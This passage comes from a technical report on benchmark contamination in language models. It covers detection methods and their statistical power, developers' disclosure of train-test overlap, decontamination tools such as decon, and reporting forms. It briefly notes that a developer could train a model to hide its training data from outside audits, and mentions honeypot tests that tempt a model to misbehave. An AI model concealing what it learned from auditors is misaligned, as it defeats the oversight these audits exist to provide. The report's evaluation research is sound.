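| Score gap | 2 points | 0 points |

The searches and the recitation test rank the second model as more contaminated, but the score comparison ranks it as less contaminated. Across these two models, the rank correlation between exact search and the score gap is −1, although neither result is wrong. So a low correlation doesn't prove that a method is faulty.

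Dekoninck and colleagues define contamination in terms of performance and contrast this with the traditional definition, under which a model is contaminated if any information passed from the benchmark into its training. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of problems in evaluating language models, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) write that one needs to know what each detection method was meant to detect, what access it had and how its users had calibrated it before treating two results as a disagreement about the model.

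The argument by Samuel and colleagues is stronger for their own five methods than for the four in the example, because all five test whether a model has memorised the benchmark's own text, though they test different kinds of memory. A model may recognise a sentence that it can't complete, as the fine-tuned models did in the quiz experiments by Golchin and Surdeanu. It may also not have memorised the published order of the items if training shuffled them.

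A real contradiction arises when people turn the results into verdicts on whether a model has seen the benchmark. But a recitation test that finds nothing doesn't justify concluding that the model hasn't seen the benchmark, because it may have seen items that it can't recite.

The same distinction explains most of the disagreement over DROP, where OpenAI reported an overlap of 21% for GPT-4 and Samuel and colleagues found no contamination. Many of OpenAI's matches may have been passages without their questions. For the completion test, Samuel and colleagues asked GPT-4 to finish ten items. If OpenAI's figure was right, a random sample of ten would include about two items that GPT-4 had seen, and about one such sample in ten would include none. GPT-4 might also have been unable to recite items it had seen.

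In the wording quiz, GPT-4 picked the original for 57% of the DROP test items. This is well above OpenAI's figure if it is read as an estimate of the fraction of items exposed. Samuel and colleagues did not count it as a detection, apparently because the quiz gave high figures for so many benchmarks. Their finding of "none" therefore depended partly on the threshold they used.

### Three ways to be wrong

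The methods disagree partly because they measure different quantities and partly because of mistakes. The table lists four causes, the first of which involves no error.

| Cause | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Different quantities | Exact search gives 10% and the score gap is 2 points | State what each method counts |
| Arbitrary cut-off | GPT-4 recognises 57% of DROP items, and nobody knows what a clean model would get | Set the cut-off on items with known exposure |
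| Mismatched reference set | The "unseen" texts are newer or harder than the suspect ones | See whether a classifier can separate the two sets without using the model |
| Low power | An auditor asks for ten completions when the model has seen a quarter of the items | Calculate the smallest exposed fraction the test could detect |

An arbitrary cut-off can turn similar measurements into opposite verdicts. For example, Samuel and colleagues say that the completion test's p-values suggest contamination for Claude 3 on HumanEval (0.06) and for GPT-4 on Big Bench Hard (0.10), but both would count as clean at the more usual cut-off of 0.05. They also point out that the same method's match rule, which looks at the completions themselves, flagged neither case using the same ten items.

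A mismatched reference set usually causes false alarms, and low power causes misses. Zarzecki and colleagues found both kinds of error in their audit.

Errors from low power and errors from a mismatched reference set are easy to confuse when a study reports only how often a method was wrong. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, argue that researchers should report the two separately. Collecting more items can help a test with low power, but it makes the effect of a mismatched reference set worse.

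Shihab and colleagues' own experiments show how easily a mismatch can happen. In six of them, the seen and unseen texts came from different collections, and a classifier that never used the language model could tell them apart with an AUROC of about 95%. The researchers therefore do not treat those results as evidence about memorisation. In later experiments, they split each collection at random and trained the model on one half, and the classifier's AUROC fell to between 48% and 54%.

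Even this did not always work. For two of the six models and collections in that set, the test flagged clean items in 29% and 57% of trials instead of the intended 5%, although the texts had passed the classifier check. A method should therefore also be tested on items known to be clean, to confirm that its false alarm rate is close to the intended rate.

### How much exposure a test can detect

When a test finds no contamination, it helps to know how much it could have detected. Shihab and colleagues give a formula for this, which applies to tests that give each item a suspicion score and compare the benchmark's average score with the average for clean items.

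The formula needs a measure of how well the scores separate seen from unseen items, which they call the efficacy, e:

e = difference between the average scores of seen and unseen items / standard deviation of the unseen items' scores

Suppose Min-K% Prob averages −4.0 on unseen items, with a standard deviation of 1.0, and −3.8 on seen items. Then e is 0.2. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the AUROC is about 56%.

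If the model has seen only some of the benchmark, the average moves by only part of that difference. With an exposed fraction of 30%, it moves by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 standard deviations. The average of m items also varies by chance, with a standard error of 1/√m standard deviations. So the shift, measured in standard errors, is

exposed fraction × e × √m

To keep false positives to 5%, the auditor flags a benchmark only if its average is more than 1.645 standard errors above the clean average. A shift of exactly that size would be flagged only half of the time, because chance pushes the result below the line as often as above it. To reach a power of 80%, the shift has to be larger by another 0.841 standard errors, which makes 2.486 in total. Therefore

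smallest detectable fraction = 2.486 / (e√m)

The table applies this to four benchmarks. The third column assumes the auditor knows exactly what a clean model would score on average. In practice, the auditor has to estimate this average from a limited number, n, of clean items, which adds uncertainty. Shihab and colleagues account for this uncertainty by replacing m with 1/(1/m + 1/n). The fourth column uses n = 250, as in their experiments. The last column shows a much stronger signal with the clean average known.

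| Benchmark | Items | e = 0.2, clean average known | e = 0.2, 250 clean items | e = 1, clean average known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 97% | Not detectable | 19% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 56% | 96% | 11% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 34% | 86% | 7% |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 10% | 79% | 2% |

If e is 0.2, a test of HumanEval would reliably find contamination only if the model had seen nearly the whole benchmark. It would usually miss contamination of 25%, OpenAI's figure for GPT-4. Contamination looks much easier to detect in MMLU because that benchmark is so large. This advantage nearly disappears when the auditor has only 250 clean items, because uncertainty about the clean average then matters more than the size of the benchmark.

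An e of 0.2 may also be too high for pre-training data. Most of the AUROC values that Fu and colleagues found on such data were between 49% and 53%. An AUROC of 52% corresponds to an e of about 0.07, and a test that weak would detect contamination only if the model had seen almost all of GSM8K.

The formula also helps explain the results for the deliberately contaminated Llama 2. Comparing 100 items from a half-exposed training split with 100 from an unexposed test split would reliably detect the exposure only if e were at least 0.70. For GSM8K, where a quarter of the training split was exposed, e would have to be at least 1.41. Min-K% Prob could therefore have responded to the exposure in these splits, but too weakly for a comparison of this size to detect it reliably.

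A better test can detect more contamination, but Shihab and colleagues prove that the power of any test is limited by the fraction of items the model was exposed to, the number of items, and how differently the model behaves on seen and unseen ones. If training on the items leaves no trace in the outputs the auditor can observe, testing more of them won't reveal the contamination.

### How strong the traces are

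To measure e for different kinds of exposure, Shihab and colleagues trained a Pythia model with 160 million parameters on ordinary text mixed with items from SQuAD, the reading-comprehension test. The model saw each item four times, in one of four forms. For every run, they also trained a matching model on the same ordinary text without the SQuAD items, and subtracted any difference that appeared there too. The averages over five runs were:

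| What the model saw | Effect on the loss, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| The exact question and answer | 1.01 |
| A paraphrased question with its answer | 0.70 |
| The item with its words in a different order | 0.44 |
| The answer or explanation only | −0.01 |

If e had these values for GSM8K, and the auditor knew the clean average, the smallest detectable fraction would be about 7% for exact copies, 10% for paraphrases and 16% for shuffled words. Exposure to answers alone would be undetectable. The conditions favoured detection, because the exposure was recent, repeated and concentrated in a small model. The results for the different forms are also not fully comparable, since only 138 of the 200 items had an acceptable paraphrase.

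Averaged over the runs, exposure to answers alone seemed to have an effect of 0.19. The matching models, which had not seen the answers, showed the same difference, so exposure did not cause it. An auditor without these models as a control could easily have mistaken the difference for a weak trace of contamination.

### When the formula fails

Shihab and colleagues also used the formula in reverse, to calculate how many items an auditor would need for a power of 80%. They fixed the exposed fraction at 20% and measured e on one set of texts, then tried the calculated number of items on fresh texts from the same collections.

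The formula failed in all nine experiments that passed their checks. It gave sample sizes of 14 to 72 items, and the real power was between 1% and 74%. In most cases the auditor would have needed 1.2 to 1.9 times as many items. The researchers doubt that a change in e was the main problem, because e had stayed fairly stable between the two sets of texts in earlier experiments. They suspect that the bell-curve approximation breaks down with so few items and that their test was stricter than the formula assumes, but they did not test these explanations separately.

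The formula gave small sample sizes in these experiments because the signals were very strong, with e between about 1.7 and 3.5. It can still be useful for large benchmarks, since the approximation should be more accurate with the 1,319 items of GSM8K. But all the errors overstated the power, so it is safer to treat the percentages above as upper limits.

Simulation worked better than the formula. For each possible number of items, the researchers drew scores at random from items with known exposure, ran the actual test many times and counted how often it detected the contamination. The numbers they chose this way gave power between 79% and 92% in eight of the nine experiments. In the ninth, the simulation never reached the target power, so it produced no number. The formula had produced 22 items for that experiment, which gave a power of 1%.

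They also developed a procedure that gives a guaranteed minimum for the exposed fraction, such as "at least 10%, with 95% confidence", without assuming normal distributions. The guarantee holds, but in their experiments the minimum was always zero. With signals like theirs, an auditor would need about 3,500 to 79,000 items in each group to establish an exposed fraction of 10% to 20%. HumanEval and GSM8K are far too small.

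All of these calculations need items with known exposure. An outside auditor of a closed model usually has none, so they can't measure e. If the auditor finds no contamination, nobody can tell whether the test would have missed contamination in 5% of the benchmark or in all of it.

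## What developers disclose about their own checks

Developers have the training text, so they can search it for test items directly. They could publish overlap rates and the model's scores on items that don't overlap. They could also tell auditors which items were and weren't in the training text, which auditors need to know to measure how well a detector works. Most developers publish very little of this information.

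### Overlap figures in 2024 and 2025

Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, examined the flagship models of 30 developers, using results published before September 2024. (This is a different group from the one that wrote GSM1k.) A model passed if its training data was public, or if its developer gave overlap figures for the public benchmarks on which it reported scores and clearly described how it had calculated the overlap.

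Nine of the 30 models passed. Four, from EleutherAI, AI2, Together AI and BigCode, had public training data. The developers of the other five (OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen2, Writer's Palmyra X V3 and Apple's model) had published their methods and results. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro failed because Google gave too little detail about its method. The researchers found no analysis for the remaining 20, which included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2.

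Developers could pass fairly easily because Zhang and colleagues did not judge the quality of the developers' methods, which they call inconsistent, opaque and often incomplete. A developer that had filtered test data out of its training data before training could pass with an implied overlap of zero, even if the filter missed most copies.

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 did well on Codeforces programming problems and that these were not contaminated. Others later found that the model solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 but none of the more recent ones they tried. Zhang and colleagues use this example to argue that overlap statistics would have revealed the contamination. But GPT-4 is one of the five models that passed because their developers published such statistics, and OpenAI had reported no contamination in these problems. Either OpenAI's search missed the relevant text or the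 newer problems were harder, and an overlap rate of zero can't show which.

A stricter count, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 items, one of which was the overlap between training data and capability tests. No company disclosed this overlap adequately, not even IBM, which scored 95 out of 100 overall.

The 13 included OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Writer, four of the five companies that had passed in 2024 with published figures. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), the Index judged them on newer models (o3, Llama 4, Qwen 3 and Palmyra X5). Part of the apparent sharp decline may come from the stricter rule, which required an overlap figure for every capability test on which a company reported results. A company with figures for only some of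 its tests would also get zero.

In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, which reproduces the company's answers for the Index, Google says that it cleaned Gemini 2.5 Pro's training data using n-grams, semantic similarity and other models. It also reports results on private benchmarks such as HiddenMath, so that it doesn't have to rely only on cleaning. Google got no point because it gave no overlap figures. The form's example of a good answer takes only a few lines to name a matching method and give overlap rates for four benchmarks (1.6%, 4%, 3% and 9%).

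### The filters that developers describe

Spiesberger and colleagues collected the decontamination methods described in nine model reports. They reproduced four of the methods and ran them on the semantic duplicates they had found in Olmo 3's training data. The last two columns show the share of those duplicates that each method removed.

| Model | Method described | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
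|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 13-grams | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| GPT-4 | 50-character strings | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Exact copies, partial copies and 20-grams | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| Olmo 3 | 13-grams, then further checks on the matches | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10-grams | | |
| Qwen and Qwen 2.5-Math | 13-grams | | |
| Llama 3 | Exact copies | | |
| Gemini 2.5 | N-grams of unstated length and an unspecified semantic method | | |

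All the methods that developers described in any detail compare wording. Only Google mentions comparing meaning, and it does not explain how the comparison works. The researchers also tried other standard filters, one on CodeForces and three on MBPP. All the methods combined removed only 10.87% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.57% of the MBPP duplicates.

These percentages probably understate how well the filters work. The Olmo team had already cleaned the data, which may have removed the copies that are easiest to find. Most of the remaining duplicates were either different problems with the same solution or more general versions of the test problem, and these filters do not check for either.

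But 15.3% of the CodeForces duplicates repeated the test problem almost word for word. GPT-4's method, the most effective of the four, removed 6.52% of all the duplicates. Even if everything it removed was one of these near-copies, it missed more than half of them.

Developers' descriptions of their checks can be hard to interpret. For Llama 3, Spiesberger and colleagues list only exact matching, but Zhang and colleagues cite the same Meta paper as an example of n-gram matching that allows gaps. The two groups may have relied on different parts of the paper, which covers several stages of training.

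Spiesberger and colleagues found that reports on newer models either don't mention decontamination or refer readers to an older report. Readers may have to follow several such references. The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), for example, refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for architecture, and its entry on training data also starts with the statement that the model is based on 3.6 Flash.

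### An audit of 41 documents

Angulo and colleagues checked what developers and researchers report about each of their five types of contamination. They sampled 20 papers on evaluation and 21 documents from seven organisations, such as system cards (the reports developers publish with a new model). Two outside coders took the first capability score in each document's main text and recorded whether the document addressed each type of contamination fully, partly or not at all. An author who had done no coding settled their disagreements.

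The first two columns of figures cover the 38 documents that the researchers kept. The last two show how often the coders agreed on 29 documents, leaving out those they had practised on.

| Type | Fully addressed | At least mentioned | Coders agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5% | 21% | 69% | 0.33 |
| Derivative | 0% | 11% | 79% | 0.00 |
| Temporal | 8% | 16% | 83% | 0.31 |
| Distributional | 8% | 11% | 79% | 0.00 |
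| Acquired | 5% | 38% | 55% | 0.24 |

(The disclosure rates for acquired contamination cover only the 21 documents in which the model had some way to find answers during the test.)

Only two of the 38 documents fully addressed direct contamination, the type most people mean by the word. None addressed all five types.

Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa can be 0 despite 79% agreement because almost all the answers were "not at all". If two coders each marked a random 10% of documents as mentioning something, they would still agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²). The actual coders mostly agreed that documents did not mention derivative or distributional contamination, and there were too few mentions to show whether they would recognise them the same way.

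For direct contamination, the two coders disagreed about nine of the 29 documents, so the 5% and 21% figures depend a lot on how the author settled the disputes. One coder later recoded five documents and matched the original answers much more closely (a kappa of 0.84), which suggests that the two coders understood the instructions differently.

System cards disclosed the least of the three kinds of document, even though they were the easiest to code. Angulo and colleagues think the reason is lack of space, since one card may cover dozens of tests. Their sampling rule may also have missed some disclosures. A developer that carefully checked its coding benchmark would get no credit if the first score in its card came from a science test. They chose this rule to measure typical practice rather than the best example in each document.

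### Newer reports

Some recent disclosures are more useful than a statement that the developer filtered its data. NVIDIA did not meet the criteria in the 2024 count, but for Nemotron 3.5 it published how many post-training samples it had removed and how many benchmark questions those samples matched.

Anthropic has started to examine the answers of finished models. According to *Section 6*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model's SWE-bench results held up after Anthropic filtered out tasks it might have memorised. A companion page on contamination explains that a Claude model compared each fix with the reference fix and scored it from 0 to 1 for memorisation. The conclusion was the same at every cut-off Anthropic tried.

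This gives readers something close to a clean-subset score, but similarity to the reference fix is an imperfect sign of memorisation. A bug may have only one obvious fix, so the filter can remove easy tasks and make the score too low. It can also keep tasks where the model used a remembered solution without copying it, which makes the score too high.

Anthropic left out its score on MMMU-Pro, a test with questions about images, because it could not resolve its concerns about contamination. Readers would have had no way to interpret the score.

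Google's documentation for its open model Gemma 4 is less informative. According to Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, Google says it removed benchmark material but doesn't describe how. Kili adds that Gemma's improvement on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, can't come from contamination because the pre-training data ended in January 2025. That cutoff excludes the 2026 problems from the pre-training data, but post-training data collected later could contain them, and the model could have practised on very similar problems from earlier years.

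OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it updated the card to clarify which of its alignment tests it had built after training. Those tests can't have been in the training data. The update also explains how one test, a "honeypot" that gives the model a tempting chance to misbehave, relates to the training.

The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complain in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) that the card gives almost no details about OpenAI's internal test of hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). It doesn't give the number of test items, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. A score of 90% has a standard error of 3 points on a test of 100 items, but only 0.3 points on a test of 10,000.

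OpenAI built ExploitBench to test hacking skills. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, dates the test to June–August 2026 and describes it as an answer to the objection that models had already seen the vulnerabilities in older tests. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which the company published under European law, the web crawl for the model ended in about May 2026, but some of the other training data dates from as late as 6 August. A vulnerability that became public in June could therefore have reached the model through this other data. Only OpenAI could check this, by searching the newer data for each vulnerability.

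### What readers cannot work out

Even developers that describe their filters rarely report how many copies the filters miss. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, and 100 of them are in the training data in some form. One developer's filter finds 80 of these and another's finds 20. Both developers delete what they found and report that no matches remain. The first model was still exposed to 20 items, or 2% of the benchmark, and the second to 80, or 8%. If exposure raised the score on those items by an average of 18 points, the first model's benchmark score would be about 0.4 points too high and the second's about 1.4.

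If the developers reported overlap before deleting anything, the second developer would look better, with a rate of 2% compared with 8% for the first, because its filter found less. A low overlap rate is therefore reassuring only if the developer also shows that the filter can find copies. The tests by Spiesberger and colleagues are a start, but they cover two programming benchmarks and use a broad definition of a duplicate.

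Companies also mean different things by "decontaminated". The longest unchanged run in the copied ferry question with three changed words is twelve words. If one shared run is enough for a filter to remove a document, a 10-gram filter would remove this copy, while a 13-gram or 20-gram filter would keep it. The 10-gram filter would also remove the harmless maths worksheet, which shares only a twelve-word stock phrase with the question. Neither choice is clearly wrong, but a reader who sees only "decontaminated" can't tell which errors the developer accepted.

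Readers cannot correct a ranking without knowing how much contamination raised each model's score. Suppose model A scores 85% and model B scores 83%. If contamination added 4 points to A's score and 1 point to B's, the corrected scores are 81% and 82%, so B ranks higher.

Correcting only one score can make the comparison less accurate. If contamination added 3 points to both scores, the corrected scores are 82% for A and 80% for B, so A is still better. But if only A's developer publishes the correction, readers will compare A's 82% with B's uncorrected 83% and wrongly conclude that B is better.

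When developers publish nothing, outsiders must rely on membership tests, recitation and comparisons with new questions. Zhang and colleagues warn that a developer could defeat some of these methods by training the model not to reveal its training data. Filters that stop models from reciting copyrighted text already cause a similar difficulty.

Comparisons with new questions also become harder when training data is very recent. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on the European market on 3 September 2026, four weeks after the latest date of its training data. An auditor on release day would have needed a question written in those four weeks to be sure it was new to the model. The training data also includes conversations from products such as ChatGPT, subject to users' privacy settings, so a question that someone had pasted into a chat could be in the data even if it was never on the web.

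Outsiders sometimes find convincing evidence of contamination. Zhang and colleagues report that the research organisation Transluce found Claude 3.5 producing memorised answers to security puzzles that were broken. A correct answer to a puzzle that can't be solved in its present form is hard to explain without memory or a leak. But few benchmarks contain such errors, and many accusations stay unresolved. For example, some people accused OpenAI of cheating with its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. OpenAI denied it, and outsiders had no way to settle the question.

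### Reasons for secrecy

Google gives security as its main reason for withholding information about its training data. It told Stanford CRFM that detailed descriptions could help attackers insert harmful text into the data or extract private information from it. This is a reasonable argument against publishing a list of websites, but a much weaker one against publishing the share of HumanEval problems that a search found in the data, since an attacker couldn't use that number to learn which pages Google uses.

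Google also mentions trade secrets, though in answers about other matters. It declined to publish figures on the computing needed to run Gemini because competitors could combine them with other details to work out its approach. Overlap rates could in principle help competitors too, since a high rate on a programming test might suggest that the developer had used a lot of programming exercises. But Google had already named three kinds of decontamination method, and a competitor could probably learn more about its process from those than from the overlap rates.

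Copyright may be a stronger reason, although Google doesn't give it in its answers about training data. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. Some benchmarks contain text from books, songs and news stories, so overlap figures could give a copyright owner useful evidence. A high overlap rate on a benchmark made of book excerpts, for example, would suggest that the developer had trained on books. When Zhang and colleagues compared benchmarks with the Pile, the matches included a passage from a novel and a line from a song.

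This risk is smaller for benchmarks made up of newly written questions, such as GSM8K and HumanEval, so a developer worried about lawsuits could start with those.

Zhang and colleagues propose that developers who keep their training data secret publish overlap statistics instead. Each developer would choose its own matching method and report an overlap figure for every public benchmark on which it publishes a score. Zhang and colleagues compare this to statisticians publishing confidence intervals with their results. The comparison is only partly right, because a 95% confidence interval has the same definition whoever calculates it, while a 5% overlap rate depends on the matching rule. Developers would at least have to describe their rule, and readers could see which scores had no reported check.

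Another option is for an independent organisation to search the training data confidentially on the developer's own computers and publish only the results. This would also help with private benchmarks, whose owners don't want to give the questions to a developer, because the checker could keep the questions secret. The Transparency Index gives a point to companies that name an independent organisation with access to their training data. Google declined to answer that item, again for security reasons.

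Large developers cannot convincingly object that disclosure takes too much work. A company that filters its data has already done the search, so reporting the counts takes little extra work. It can also calculate a clean-subset score from answers the model has already given.

Searching by meaning takes more computing power, but it is feasible. Spiesberger and colleagues needed two days on eight H100 graphics processors to turn 260 gigabytes of text into embeddings. At about four bytes per token, ten trillion tokens is 40,000 gigabytes, which would take roughly 2,500 processor-days at the same rate, or two and a half days on 1,000 processors. Judging the candidate matches would add to this, but companies that train models on this scale have far more computing power than that. Retraining a model after finding a leak is much more expensive, which is why OpenAI didn't retrain GPT-3, but developers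 can publish the size of a leak without retraining.

Openness can hurt the developers who practise it, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Spiesberger and colleagues could find the ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's data only because the Olmo team had published it. They warn that treating Olmo as unusually contaminated would be unfair and would encourage other developers to keep their data secret. The Olmo team did benefit, because outsiders found an error that it could then fix. A company whose sales depend on benchmark scores may not think that benefit is worth the embarrassment.

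It is also reasonable to worry that readers will misunderstand the figures. The very high overlap rates that OpenAI reported for GPT-3 on some reading tests would have been misleading on their own. But OpenAI also published scores on the unflagged items and the results of its manual checks, so readers could judge how serious the overlap was.

### Legal duties

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to publish a summary of their training content. The form that OpenAI completed for GPT-6 Astra covers the amount of data, public datasets, licensed material, web crawling, user data and text generated by other models. It also has fields for how the company respects copyright opt-outs and removes illegal content, but none for overlap between the training data and benchmarks.

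The form ends with an optional box for other information about data processing. A developer could give its matching rule and a few overlap rates there, but OpenAI entered "N/A".

The summary still shows some ways test items could have entered the data. OpenAI trained the model on more than ten trillion tokens, including text from Common Crawl, a public web archive. It also used text generated by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, which could have included test items if those models had memorised any. Readers can't estimate the exposed fraction from this information.

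The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. Wan and colleagues found that signatories were slightly more transparent overall, mainly because they published more about matters such as usage policies. None adequately disclosed benchmark overlap. Companies may give regulators more information in private, but that doesn't help someone comparing published scores.

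California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act deals mainly with catastrophic risks. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but these requirements don't address the accuracy of ordinary benchmark scores. Wan and colleagues do not expect market pressure to make companies more open about many of the subjects they now disclose least, and suggest that governments consider whether to intervene.

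## Existing tools and reporting forms, and why none is standard

Anyone with access to training text can search it for test items with a free program. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2), which makes the open Olmo models, publishes one called decon, and at least four model and data projects used it in 2026. But the projects used different settings, searched for different benchmarks and disagreed about which matches to remove, so their results are hard to compare.

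### How decon scores a match

AI2 describes the program Decon in an appendix to *Olmo 3* (2025). Decon divides each benchmark item into a question, an answer (if the benchmark's file includes one) and, for reading tests, a passage. It then cuts the questions into n-grams, five tokens long by default, and builds an inverted index, which lists the items that contain each n-gram. To make lookups fast, it stores the n-grams as hashes, which are numbers calculated from the text.

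The program moves through the training text and looks up an n-gram every few tokens. Most lookups find nothing. When one succeeds, the program works outwards in both directions, one token at a time, and keeps track of which items still match. It drops an item after 11 misses, so a copy with a few edits can still count as a single match. It then calculates

question overlap = total weight of the question's n-grams found / total weight of all its n-grams

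Rare n-grams have more weight than common ones, which reduces the false positives from stock phrases. The program scores the answer and the passage separately, and counts them only if they appear near the matching question. For an item with a question and an answer, the combined score is

0.75 × question overlap + 0.25 × answer overlap

If an item also has a passage, decon gives the question a weight of 0.7, the answer 0.2 and the passage 0.1. A shared passage alone therefore can't make an item count as contaminated, although it could under the GPT-3 rule. When a question has fewer than 20 different n-grams, decon moves some of the question's weight to the other parts.

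Under these weights, a web page that copies a question perfectly but omits its answer scores 0.75 in AllenAI's *decon*, below the default cut-off of 0.8. But if the benchmark's file contains no answers, the question has all the weight and the same page scores 1. The example of contamination on *decon*'s code page is a physics question about a silvered lens. The excerpt from the training text contains the question and two answer options, both wrong.

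A programmer could not safely rebuild decon from the appendix. The appendix says that short texts need a stronger match, but its formula leaves the scores of texts up to 20 tokens long unchanged and multiplies the scores of texts of 50 tokens or more by 0.8, which would make long texts harder to flag. The formula was probably meant to give the required score, which would then fall from 1 to 0.8 as texts get longer.

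### Four projects that used decon

The K2 team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence used decon to clean the training data for six open models. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), the team lengthened the question n-grams from five tokens to eight, so that a match required a longer overlap, and removed documents that scored 0.85 or higher.

These changes can determine whether an edited copy stays in the data. Suppose a web page copies a 60-token question and its answer but replaces two of the question's tokens, far apart and away from either end. The question has 56 runs of five tokens, and each replacement breaks five of them, so 46 (82%) still match. Of its 53 runs of eight tokens, only 37 (70%) still match. If all n-grams have equal weight, the page scores 0.87 with 5-grams and 0.77 with 8-grams. Decon would flag the page with its default settings but not with the K2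 team's settings.

The team searched for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which it reports results. For those 18, it found 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents, and 84.6% of the matches were with MMLU or its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. These figures leave out two sets of data that the team had not finished cleaning. Removing these matches protects the scores in the team's own report, but any matches with the other benchmarks are still in the data and could raise the models' scores if someone else tests the models on them.

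In *MidTool*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used decon to check for contamination in text meant to teach models to use software tools. They kept the default settings except for the minimum text length, which they lowered to include short benchmark items. Decon flagged fewer than 20 possible matches with their three benchmarks. They inspected all of them and judged every one a false positive. The flagged texts were ordinary programming documentation that shared some phrases with the benchmarks.

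Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this search can only rule out copied wording. The search found no real copies, so it also provides no evidence that decon would have found one with these settings. They could have checked this by planting test items in the data first.

The developers of an Arabic model family that builds on K2-Horizon had to adapt decon to Arabic. *Jais 3* (2026) reports that one tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) needs an average of 4.17 tokens per Arabic word, so eight tokens would cover less than two words. With the model's own tokenizer, they cover about four. By default, decon looks up one n-gram every ten tokens, which the team found could miss short copies. Decon is guaranteed to look up an n-gram from a copied passage only if the passage contains at least ten 8-grams, which requires 17 tokens. Because 7.61% of the benchmark entries were at risk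 of being missed, the team looked up an n-gram every three tokens instead.

The search matched 111,089 lines in the main training text, but the team removed only 15,689. The other 86% matched only text that does not identify a particular test item. Many matches across the team's searches were Quranic verses and standard instructions, which appear in thousands of documents as well as in the benchmarks. *FLUX* (2026), by contrast, describes a project that automatically removed all 243 documents above its cut-off, out of about 62 million. It calls the remaining data "contamination-free", but a search for similar wording cannot establish that.

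### Other programs

Some organisations have more than one tool. AI2 also publishes a toolkit it developed for its Tülu models. *Optimsyn* (2026) used this toolkit to look for exact copies, shared 5-grams and texts with similar embeddings.

NVIDIA's public module, described in *Downstream Task Decontamination*, deletes the matching words and some of the text around them, then keeps any remaining fragments that are long enough. The K2 team deletes the whole document. If a worksheet has one test question among 50 exercises, NVIDIA's module could keep most of it, while the K2 team would delete all of it. The number of documents removed therefore doesn't show how much text a developer removed.

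For Nemotron 3.5, NVIDIA used a different method. It finds likely matches by looking for shared 8- and 13-grams and comparing embeddings, then has Claude Opus 4.6 judge them. This method can find paraphrases that decon would miss, but other researchers can repeat it exactly only while they have access to the same version of Claude.

Some older tools have had little maintenance. A software directory's record from August 2025 shows no new code since December 2023 for LMSYS's *LLM Decontaminator*, which Yang and colleagues wrote to find rephrased test items. A similar record from March 2025 shows that liyucheng09's *Contamination Detector* (2023) had not changed for a year. An old program may still work, but one that relies on a commercial language model or search engine can stop working when the company changes its service.

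Contamination Detector searches the web for test items and labels each one as clean, question found, or question and answer found. OpenCompass, a program for running benchmarks, can use these labels to compare a model's scores on the three groups. The labels are the same for every model, even though one model's training data may have included a page that another's left out. They also go out of date as test items spread. EleutherAI's evaluation harness, which also runs benchmarks, has had an option based on GPT-3's 13-gram rule.

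LLMSanitize, a Python library that Ravaut and colleagues released with an earlier version of their survey, collects the main detection algorithms. Researchers who use it don't have to program each method themselves, but they still have to decide which result to believe when the methods disagree. The abstract of the survey's 2025 journal version no longer mentions the library.

### Public indexes, databases and canary strings

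People can also look up contamination without running a program themselves. *Infini-gram mini* provides a website for searching several large text collections. Its *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* lists contamination rates for benchmarks, and anyone can submit a new benchmark for analysis. These rates apply to the public collections that Infini-gram mini has indexed. They can't show whether a company with secret training data used the same pages or removed the test items first.

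The organisers of CONDA, a 2024 workshop on data contamination, set up a public database of evidence about particular models and datasets. Researchers can add entries through GitHub. The database is useful for finding known cases, but the absence of an entry may only mean that nobody has checked.

Some benchmark makers put a canary string, a unique random code, in their files. Developers can search for the code and delete any document that contains it, and outsiders can test whether a model can recite it. BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks, includes one. But data filtering can remove the code, as the personal blog tianpan.co (2026) points out, and the test questions could then stay in the training text. People who copy a single question into a forum post are also unlikely to include the code. And a model that can recite the code may have learned it from a page about canary strings,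 so recitation doesn't prove that the model saw the questions.

### Forms for reporting contamination

Several groups have proposed standard forms for reporting test results. The table shows how four of them deal with contamination.

| Form | What it describes | Information on contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Four-field form | One published score | Whether the evaluator controlled for each of five types |
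| Evaluation Cards | Published scores from many sources | Free text |
| STREAM | Chemistry and biology tests in AI developers' reports | None |
| Contamination Transparency Card | A benchmark when it is released | Four kinds of overlap, from exact copies to similar tasks |

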